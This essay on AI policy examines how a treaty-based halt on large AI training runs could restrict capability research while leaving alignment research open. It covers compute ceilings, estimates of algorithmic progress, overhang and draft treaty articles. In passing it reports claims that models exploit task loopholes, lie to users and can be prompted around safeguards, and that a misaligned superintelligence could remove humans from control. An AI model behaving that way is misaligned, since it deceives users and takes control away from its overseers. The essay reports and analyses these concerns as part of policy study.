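# How a halt on AI training could permit safety research while restricting capability research

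## What a training halt would stop and what it must leave open

A training halt is an agreed, enforced stop to training AI systems above a set size or capability. Researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed one, usually as an international agreement, because they fear that developers will build systems far more capable than any person before anyone knows how to control them. Most of them want the halt to last until researchers know how to make such systems safe, so at least some research has to continue in the meantime. But research also makes AI more powerful, and some of the discoveries that a halt would need to prevent do not require a large training run.

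### How developers make a model

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a halt, puts the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. Developers set the weights with an automated process rather than choosing them by hand. The process starts from random values, has the model repeatedly predict the next piece of a text, and adjusts the weights slightly after each prediction.

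After this first large run, developers train the model further, which is called post-training. They might have people rate its answers and train it towards the ones those people prefer, or have it practise on programming problems that a computer can mark. When people then use the model, its weights normally stay fixed, and producing each answer takes far less computation than training did.

A halt would restrict AI training, not use. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep the AI applications they already have but prohibit new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total measures the size of the run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and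 Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert assessment. The proposed ceiling is therefore about a hundredth of the size of those runs. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative ceiling because nobody knows what size of run would produce a dangerous system.

Post-training complicates matters. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the same assessment, describes post-training as a growing source of improvement in what models can do. A rule that covered only the first large run would leave that source open to anyone who already has a strong model. The draft treaty therefore has a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, as MIRI's *Summary* of it explains. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where the drafters work.)

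### The three inputs to progress

Models improve because developers use more computation, better algorithms, or more and better data. A limit on FLOP restricts only the computation. "Algorithm" here covers the whole training method, including the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its weights. The best-known example is the Transformer, a 2017 network design that nearly all leading language models have since built on.

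Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that give the same capability for less computation, or more capability for the same computation. To put this on one scale with computation itself, researchers use the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = FLOP used × efficiency gain since a base year

More efficient training methods would weaken the draft treaty's limit even if everyone obeyed it. If methods became ten times as efficient as they were in the base year, a run at the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would match a base-year run of 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly the scale of GPT-4, the 2023 model that MIRI names as the first to pass 10^25.

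One answer is to keep lowering the limit. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* called for thresholds and a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve, and the MIRI draft also allows for updates. But each reduction brings smaller computers under the rules. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. At that point, no sensible threshold would be left. The other answer is to slow the improvement in algorithms, which means restricting research.

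A halt could also create an "overhang", meaning unused potential that builds up during the halt and allows a sudden jump in capability when someone uses it. If factories keep producing AI chips while nobody may use them for large training runs, the first developer free to do so could train a model much larger than any that existed before. Researchers might also find many better training methods in small experiments while nobody may apply them at full scale. The first large run after the halt ended, or after somebody broke it, could then use all of those methods at once.

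Unapplied algorithms look harder to deal with than chips. Inspectors can count chips and governments can close the factories that make them, but a method can't be withdrawn once it has been published. PauseAI therefore proposed limiting the publication of more efficient training algorithms, to reduce the risk of a sudden jump in capabilities.

Not everyone thinks an overhang is much of an argument against a halt. In the LessWrong discussion of *New Report*, MIRI's announcement of its draft, one commenter considered the worry that a thirty-year pause might give way to very fast progress, and replied that anyone able to choose a gradual restart could still choose it later. This seems right as long as somebody controls the restart. But the commenter also allowed that circumstances could change in thirty years, and algorithms could improve in that time. If better algorithms make a small cluster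 enough for training, governments that control large data centres will have much less control over the restart.

### Capability research and safety research

Capability research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. Examples include new network designs and better ways to select training data. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. It is part of safety research, which includes all work meant to reduce harm from AI.

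Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, is also part of that group. It is needed because developers train models instead of programming their behaviour, so they cannot trace a fault to a line of code as they could in ordinary software. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes identify features inside a model that correspond to particular inputs or outputs, and even activate them. But nobody can say with confidence why a model made a particular choice, or what it would do in a situation unlike those in its training.

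Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might check whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it cheats when there is no sign that anyone is watching. A halt would depend on such tests. Under the MIRI draft, the international body in charge of the technical rules could test new models to decide whether the training limits were still low enough.

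These definitions classify work by its purpose or main effect. A single experiment can still advance both safety and capabilities, and much of the difficulty in designing a halt comes from such experiments.

### Who wants a halt, and why

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would lead to human extinction if built with anything like current techniques and understanding. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft treaty, an attempt to spell out the agreement the book calls for.

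Scher and colleagues argue that developers cannot write a chosen goal into a model because an automated process sets its weights. Yet training produces systems that pursue goals over longer and longer tasks. If a system more capable than people had goals that its developers did not intend, it might remove humans from control, and developers would not get a second attempt. Scher and colleagues add that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still word requests to get output that developers tried to block, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users.

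None of this proves that alignment is too hard to solve in time, and Scher and colleagues say they do not fully defend that claim. They argue instead for a weaker claim, that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10% and no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

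This is decent evidence that the problem is serious and unsolved. It is weaker evidence for a halt, since someone can accept all of it and still prefer strict licensing or a joint international project. The drafters acknowledge that their plan would give up benefits from more capable AI and end the US lead in the technology. They also think it would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than the present course does.

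Other proposals are broader and less detailed. The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and it soon had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon, and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement is a single sentence with no thresholds or enforcement plan (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). PauseAI's more concrete 2024 proposal would have paused the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, with 10^25 FLOP as one of the markers. By February 2025, PauseAI had dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and was asking for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025).

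Most advocates want an international halt because a national one would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They therefore propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would press other countries to join.

As of early December 2026 no such agreement exists, and governments are discussing only principles. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Britain is seeking a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness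 about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the proposal and does not mention any limit on training.

### Why the halt depends on research

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier MIRI research agenda, defines a halt partly by its end condition, which is that the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher think this might take decades of dedicated research. The draft treaty is likewise meant to hold off superintelligence until the critical problems in alignment are solved. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence ask for both broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable and strong public support.

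If ending the halt depends on progress in alignment, a halt that also stopped alignment research would have no planned end. It could still break down. Under the MIRI draft a country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, and other countries might cheat or lose interest. Training would then resume with alignment still unsolved, and perhaps with more chips and better algorithms than before the halt.

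This reasoning has exceptions. Some people support a halt because they worry about mass unemployment or war, and alignment research would not settle those worries. A US bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, so it needs no condition for resuming (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). PauseAI also accepts that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow the training of such systems, but finding out whether alignment is possible also takes research.

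Permitting all research would fail in a different way, since better algorithms would weaken the limit on training. A workable halt therefore has to allow some research and stop the rest, and its designers have to decide where to draw the line and who applies the rule to a particular project. The MIRI draft gives the job of applying it to an international technical body, under a council that would at first consist of the United States and China. The same LessWrong commenter treated this arrangement as the draft's answer to critics who said it had no exit plan, and doubted that a rival proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, had a better one. But a body that can change the rules is not quite a plan for ending them, and it would still need research results to act on.

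A halt would also need a way to check whether researchers were complying. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) named telling benign AI work from dangerous AI work as a particular challenge for verification. Large training runs are comparatively easy to find because they need thousands of expensive chips from a handful of suppliers, but research can be much smaller. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside the monitoring system. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is about the size of one at a well-funded university lab. It could not train a leading model, but a researcher could use it to test an idea for training one more cheaply.

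## How better algorithms undermine a cap on training

If training methods improve by the same factor every year, the formula for effective compute becomes:

effective compute = C × g^t

Here C is the computation used, in FLOP, g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since the base year. With g = 3, the same run is equivalent to one using three times as much base-year computation after one year and 27 times as much after three.

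### What happens to a fixed ceiling

The largest training run on record at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, is the one for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24. A run at the ceiling would match it once g^t reached 500, which gives:

t = ln 500 / ln g

At g = 3 this takes about 5.7 years, and at g = 9 about 2.8 years.

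Developers have probably passed Grok 4 since then. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This is an outsider's estimate, but the exact size of today's largest run matters much less than the value of g. Using this estimate instead of Grok 4's compute adds only about ten months at g = 3 and five months at g = 9.

Models as strong as Grok 4 already exist, so matching it would not be a disaster in itself. But after that, anyone allowed to train at the ceiling could build a stronger model, and the ceiling would no longer keep AI roughly where it was when the halt began.

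Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch also shrinks threefold. To give the same protection, the draft's limit of 16 H100 chips for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. After five years it would be about a fifteenth of an H100, which is within the range of a gaming computer. If the computation needed fell ninefold each year (g = 9), the limit would reach a single chip in about 15 months. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong even if it worked.

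### How fast training methods have improved

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others. They collected data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating performance to computation and time. The paper is still the standard reference, but its estimate is highly uncertain. A later recalculation with updated data gave a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. They also assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false.

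More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from the problem that any single test of AI soon becomes too easy to be informative. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation in this way:

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

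The number k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama series, because models in one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. A yearly rise in b means an efficiency gain of exp(rise in b / k). With central values of 0.297 for the rise in b and 0.168 for k, the gain is about 6× a year.

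That figure describes the most capable models at each date. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 9× a year for the models with the best algorithms for their size, with estimates from 3× to 40×. The 9× figure seems more relevant to a cap, because developers who could not use more computation would choose the most efficient training method available. Most of the spread comes from k. The Llama 2 models imply 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 models 30×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 result but have no strong reason to drop it.

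They also estimated that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if computation stayed fixed. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart on the same scale, so at that rate better algorithms and data alone would produce an equally large improvement in about three and a half years.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an analysis by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the computation needed to match a given model falls. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any before, and fitted a line through them. The required computation fell by a median of 16× a year across levels, and by a weighted average of about 60×. Overall, Scher estimated 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. In the comments, one critic called the method unreliable because the results for individual levels ran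 from about 2× to almost 30,000×, but agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of catching up.

Catching up is faster partly because of distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of the training computation, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers could still use distillation during a halt because the strong models trained earlier would still exist. It would help capped runs reach the present frontier, but it is much less useful for going beyond that frontier.

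The lowest recent estimate is a combined gain of 1.57× a year from better data and better model recipes. It comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, for which Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data contributed 12× over the whole period and better recipes 3.7×. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the proposed ceiling, and the experiment left out post-training, where many recent gains have come from.

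The last column of the table below shows the time until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches a base-year run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Years to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5–64× | 5.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms for their size | 9× | 3–40× | 2.8 |
| MIRI, catching up | 20× | 2–200× | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, overall best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 2.7 |
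| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | 13.8 |

These ranges are not comparable, because some are statistical intervals, some are personal judgements, and the narrow one for small models covers only the noise in that experiment. Where the central estimates agree, it may be by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates of 3× to 4× a year and argues that they measure quite different things.

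So nobody knows g to within a factor of several. The MIRI drafters want a halt that could last for decades, and even at 1.57× a year, a fixed ceiling would lose its margin in about 14 years. For a halt of that length, governments would have to slow the research, keep lowering the ceiling, or do both, and the uncertainty about g mainly affects how soon they would have to start.

### Three risks from continued research

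Scher and colleagues divide the danger into steady gains, sudden jumps and new paradigms.

The steady gains, represented by the yearly factor g, are the easiest of the three to manage, because governments would have plenty of warning that the agreement was weakening and could lower the limits in time.

A sudden jump in algorithmic efficiency leaves less time to respond. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by 7.2×, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, are a more recent example. Epoch AI estimates that their early gain was roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests, although they also cost more to run. The drafters worry most about innovations of this kind, which make better use of the computation spent on post-training or on running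 a model.

Inspectors might struggle to notice such a jump from test scores during a halt. Ho and colleagues tested a way to detect faster progress from these scores. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. In real data, it found a near-doubling that began around April 2024. The method depended on companies regularly releasing new frontier models for others to test. During a halt there would be few such models, and people who had secretly found a better training method would have no reason to publish scores.

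The third risk is that somebody finds a way to build AI without deep learning, the family of methods behind all current leading models. Scher and colleagues think such a method would probably need far less computation, in which case limits on large training runs would not stop it. There is little evidence on how likely this is. The risk would justify extending the restrictions to a new field once that field showed promise, as the draft allows, but it is a weaker reason to restrict every alternative approach from the start.

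All three risks would increase if AI systems did the research themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that a model able to automate much of AI development could find better algorithms quickly enough to make up for the limits on hardware. In that case they would also want controls on running models, which would be more invasive. Past values of g come from a period when people did nearly all of this work, so those values may be too low for a halt that began now.

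### Would a cap slow the research too?

Researchers need computation for their experiments. If good ideas required very large experiments, a cap on training would slow the discovery of better algorithms even without a separate rule about research.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, tested this against 36 past innovations. Each went into the first large training run of Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers had described their methods in detail. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of all its experiments and the speed of the hardware. Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit under various limits.

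About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100 chips, half the number that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. About half would also have needed no more computation than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips of an older type. Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these nine still needed many chips at once; ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

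Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. There are reasons to think the study makes research look cheaper than it is:

- It counts only the experiments that researchers published, and not the failed ones before them.
- It leaves out later work that checked whether an idea still helped in large models.
- It covers no innovations that companies kept secret.
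- It covers only the first large training run, and not post-training.

Omitting the failed experiments could leave out a lot of computation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)* reports that OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's. But the researchers in Barnett's sample had little reason to limit their use of computation. With less hardware, they could have run smaller experiments, stopped unpromising ones earlier, and looked for ideas that suit small computers.

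Research is also using more computation. Among innovations that used a significant amount, the total computation used rose about 2.5× a year. If that continued, the median innovation by 2028 would use 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a strict cap would exclude a good deal of research. However, this is a projection of what well-funded researchers would use, which may be more than they would need.

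*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used experiments on small models to separate innovations that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. The innovations that help at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5× even in the small models, so the paper concluded that restrictions on hardware cannot stop all progress. This seems right, but 3.5× is not much for several years of innovations, since at g = 3 it is little more than a year of progress.

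### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the main reason to think a cap would do more than Barnett's count suggests. To find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that the standard estimate implies for 2012 to 2023, they replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. Most changes altered the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move to the Transformer itself, gave a 7.9× gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7×. Adding published estimates for things they could not test brought the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

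Their explanation is that some inventions improve efficiency more in larger runs. They replace the single number for an efficiency gain with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with C / f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C operations. If f is constant, the gain is the same at every scale. But suppose the old method's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) and the new method's in proportion to C^(−b), with b larger than a. Setting the two errors equal shows that f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b), so the new method's advantage grows with the size of the run.

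They found this pattern when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading design before it. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extending the curves to the scale of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated that the move from the LSTM to the early Transformer multiplied efficiency by 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of text multiplied it by another 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

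If this is correct, much of the progress that researchers attributed to a steady flow of new ideas came from using one or two old ideas in larger and larger training runs. A cap on training would stop that part of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues note that regulatory limits on computation may therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. They also expect ideas that help only in large models to be harder to discover under such limits, since these can look mediocre in small experiments.

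*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates the size of the effect by comparing real history with a world where every run stayed at 10^18 FLOP. It uses an earlier version of the paper, with somewhat higher totals. In that world, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. That corresponds to g of about 1.9, and the ceiling would match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after nearly ten years rather than six. Almost all the remaining progress in this calculation comes from the Transformer. Without another invention of that size, g would be much lower.

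*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also ties progress closely to computation. In its theoretical model, halving the growth of computation halves the growth of the "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. A near-complete stop to growth is far outside the conditions the model describes, so using it to forecast the effects of a halt would be risky.

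The evidence for scale dependence also has weaknesses. Epoch AI objects that Gundlach and colleagues ran their LSTM experiments below 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the results by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues say that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and that they did not test changes in data or anything invented after 2023. The omission of data may be the more serious problem. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Patel and his co-author suggest that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, since large models can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. If so, some of the gains would be greatest in the small runs that a cap permits.

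The proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is still large, at about 75 times the scale of the 2023 models in this analysis, so a developer training at the ceiling would already have nearly the full benefit of the Transformer. Scale dependence is therefore a reason to expect slower improvement under a cap, but it does not make the models that people could train at the ceiling today any weaker.

### How broad a research ban would have to be

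Barnett counted innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each one was worth, so both can be right. The clearest example is the Transformer, which was the most valuable invention of the period but needed only one machine with eight chips. A cap at the treaty's level would not have prevented it.

If Barnett's result is the better guide, the restrictions would have to cover very small projects, including experiments that fit in a university lab and engineering work that needs almost no training. Inspectors who looked only at large clusters would miss about half of the relevant research, and governments would need to know something about what individual researchers were working on.

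If most gains depend on scale, a narrower ban might be enough. Forethought concludes that, for the MIRI draft, the case for banning and monitoring research is weaker than the 3× figure suggests, because a hard cap would itself prevent more of the gains. Governments could probably leave alone most of the small adjustments reported in research papers and concentrate on new architectures, data and post-training methods. But the two groups are hard to tell apart in advance. If an architecture shows its value only at large scale, both its inventor and a reviewer may fail to recognise it.

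I don't think the evidence supports a training cap without any limits on research, because a single invention like the Transformer could undo years of protection.

### The overhang objection

Some opponents of a pause argue that the resulting overhang would make progress more sudden, and so more dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, applies the argument to a six-month pause, which would slow research on algorithms only slightly and would not slow hardware improvements. Gradual progress seems safer than a jump when the pause ends, because developers can find and fix problems in weaker systems before they build stronger ones.

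The size of the jump depends on how fast chips and methods improve during the halt. If the available hardware grows by a factor of h each year and efficiency by g, then after T years the largest possible run has grown, in effective compute, by:

(h × g)^T

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5× a year as of November 2026. Suppose the hardware available to the largest developer kept growing at that rate during a five-year halt, while methods improved 3× a year. Effective compute would then jump by 7.5^5, or about 24,000×, when the halt ended. Without a halt, training computation has grown about 5× a year, so with the same improvement in methods, effective compute would grow 15× a year. The jump would therefore equal nearly four years of ordinary progress.

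By the same formula, the jump would be 243× if governments stopped the growth in chips but left research alone, and about 98× if they stopped the research but let chips accumulate. If they stopped the growth in chips and slowed g to 1.5, the jump would be under 8×, or less than a year of ordinary progress. So the objection is much stronger against a short pause on training alone than against a halt that also covers research and chip production.

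The MIRI draft restricts research and tracks new chips, but it lets existing chips remain in use and does not remove the chips it tracks. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) refers to the number of runs possible each month, which shows how quickly a developer could use these chips. By November 2026 the largest known data centre had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country which broke the agreement might move too fast for others to stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories could extend the time such a country would need to a decade or more, but it would also take away the AI services that the draft is meant to preserve.

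Governments could also lift the limits gradually, perhaps raising the ceiling fivefold at a time and testing the resulting models before each further step. Going from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about four steps. They could also approve new training methods a few at a time, so that developers would not apply years of unused ideas in a single run.

This requires someone to stay in control of the restart. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected countries outside the agreement to start catching up, after which political pressure would make a gradual restart difficult. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought an indefinite pause would either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to hold. The MIRI drafters hope to avoid this by bringing in nearly every country. They accept that leaders who feared a secret project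 elsewhere might still end the agreement early, and in that case a gradual restart would be unlikely.

Even an orderly restart would be complicated, because the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. *AI 2040*, the rival proposal, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that these goals are compatible, because larger runs make good algorithms easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Each increase in the ceiling could also make existing methods more valuable, so a fivefold increase in FLOP might produce a considerably larger increase in capability. A cautious schedule would have to depend on what the new models could do as well as how much computation went into them.

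## How treaty drafts define restricted research

The two most detailed attempts to define restricted research in a treaty both come from people connected with MIRI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (2025) accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues published the other draft treaty in November 2025. Both put their rules on research in Article VIII, but the book's draft restricts much more.

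### The two versions of Article VIII

The book draft restricts any improvement to "the methods used to create frontier models" that would make models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It defines those methods to include how the network is designed, how its weights are adjusted, how data is selected and generated, and how training is divided among many chips. Post-training is also included, but techniques that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompts, are not. The list is open-ended, so it could cover methods not yet invented.

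Scher and colleagues restrict only research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. This is how their text compares with If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*:

| Subject | Book draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any gain in capability or efficiency | Gains that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed |
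| Decentralised training | All methods, plus training methods optimised for consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that people design to evade the training limits |
| Approaches other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence |
| AI chips | Better designs and better fabrication | The same |
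| Specific applications, such as drug discovery | No exemption in Article VIII | Permitted and encouraged, unless the work advances general capabilities |

The wording on training methods probably matters most. Suppose a graduate student finds a way of selecting text that saves 5% of the computation in a training run. The book draft restricts that work, while the November draft probably doesn't, because 5% is not a dramatic saving. But 22 such savings, if they combined fully, would make training about three times as efficient, which is a year of progress at the standard estimate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that one or two large inventions produced most of the past gains, the November draft would permit less progress than this example suggests.

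Scher and colleagues define restricted research more broadly in their commentary than in the article it accompanies. The article covers only training methods with large effects. In the commentary, they write that the prohibition must cover "all research" that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, including better algorithms for running a model. A government could therefore cite the article to defend research that a rival could call a violation under the commentary.

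The two drafts also differ on making existing models cheaper to use. The book draft restricts work that makes AI more efficient to use, at least where it changes the weights. This restriction would give up some of the benefits that a halt could otherwise preserve, since people benefit from a cheaper model even if it is no more capable. But if each step costs less, a reasoning model can take more steps for the same money and give better answers.

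The book draft is very broad on approaches other than machine learning. Read literally, it covers decades-old work such as programs that plan routes or prove theorems with hand-written rules. Scher and colleagues would restrict these fields, along with brain-inspired AI and genetic algorithms, only once they showed promise.

### Controlled and banned research

Both drafts would ban only some of the research they restrict. An international office called the Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue, but national governments would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing banned research.

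The terms vary between documents. The November draft uses "prohibited" where the book draft uses "banned". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) uses "restricted research" to mean only banned work, a narrower meaning than in the treaties.

Neither version of Article VIII gives a criterion for telling controlled work from banned work. Under the book draft, the student's 5% saving could be controlled or banned. The division would decide, with a representative from every member country. It would also interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers, and revise the definitions as circumstances changed.

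In the book draft, the division is part of a new International Superintelligence Agency. The head of the agency would propose changes to the boundaries, and a council of 15 countries would approve them by consensus, or by majority vote if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the council. If waiting would create a security risk, the head could change the boundaries immediately, for up to 30 days. The November draft puts the division in a Coalition Technical Body, under the US–Chinese council.

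Some power to reclassify research is clearly necessary, because if somebody published an invention as important as the Transformer, follow-up work that had seemed harmless would become dangerous within weeks. But neither version of Article VIII includes a grace period, so a researcher could start a permitted project and find halfway through that it had become illegal.

The division might also permit too much research. When MIRI announced the November draft, one reader worried that such a committee would face strong pressure to allow more research and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it had not. Governments would add to that pressure if their own companies stood to gain.

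Both drafts forbid countries from conducting or assisting banned research. Governments may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it, or supply it with controlled chips or tools. Scher and colleagues want to stop people from evading the ban by dividing a project among countries so that no government is responsible for it. Their example is a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

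Teaching and publishing are harder to define than funding and chips. Neither version of Article VIII has an exception for methods that are already public. If the division banned research on a family of network designs, it is unclear whether a university could still teach how the existing ones work. The clause also binds only governments, so each country would need its own law to stop a private journal or website from publishing restricted research.

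Even an unclear ban could deter many people. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Scher (2026) expects that criminal penalties would reduce frontier AI research effort to roughly 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

The same penalties would also deter people whose work is legal. An alignment researcher who could not tell whether a project was banned might well drop it, and would probably give up more readily than someone already willing to join a secret project.

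### No exemption for alignment research

Neither version of Article VIII names alignment research, interpretability or evaluations as permitted, though the drafters seem to want this work to continue. In the book draft, a separate article lets countries make voluntary contributions to alignment and interpretability research, and another allows exemptions from the training limits for safety evaluations. Scher and colleagues include a strong alignment field, with years of successful results, among the possible conditions for ending the halt. But funding the field would not make every project in it legal, and the exemptions for evaluations would not extend to the research rules.

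Alignment research would therefore be legal only if it fell outside the definition or if the division classified it as controlled. Much research that examines an existing model without trying to improve it should fall outside both definitions. A better way of training a model on human feedback would probably fall inside the book draft's definition, whatever the researcher's reason for developing it, because it would change the weights and make the model more capable at many tasks. Under the November draft, whether it fell inside the definition would depend on how large the improvement was.

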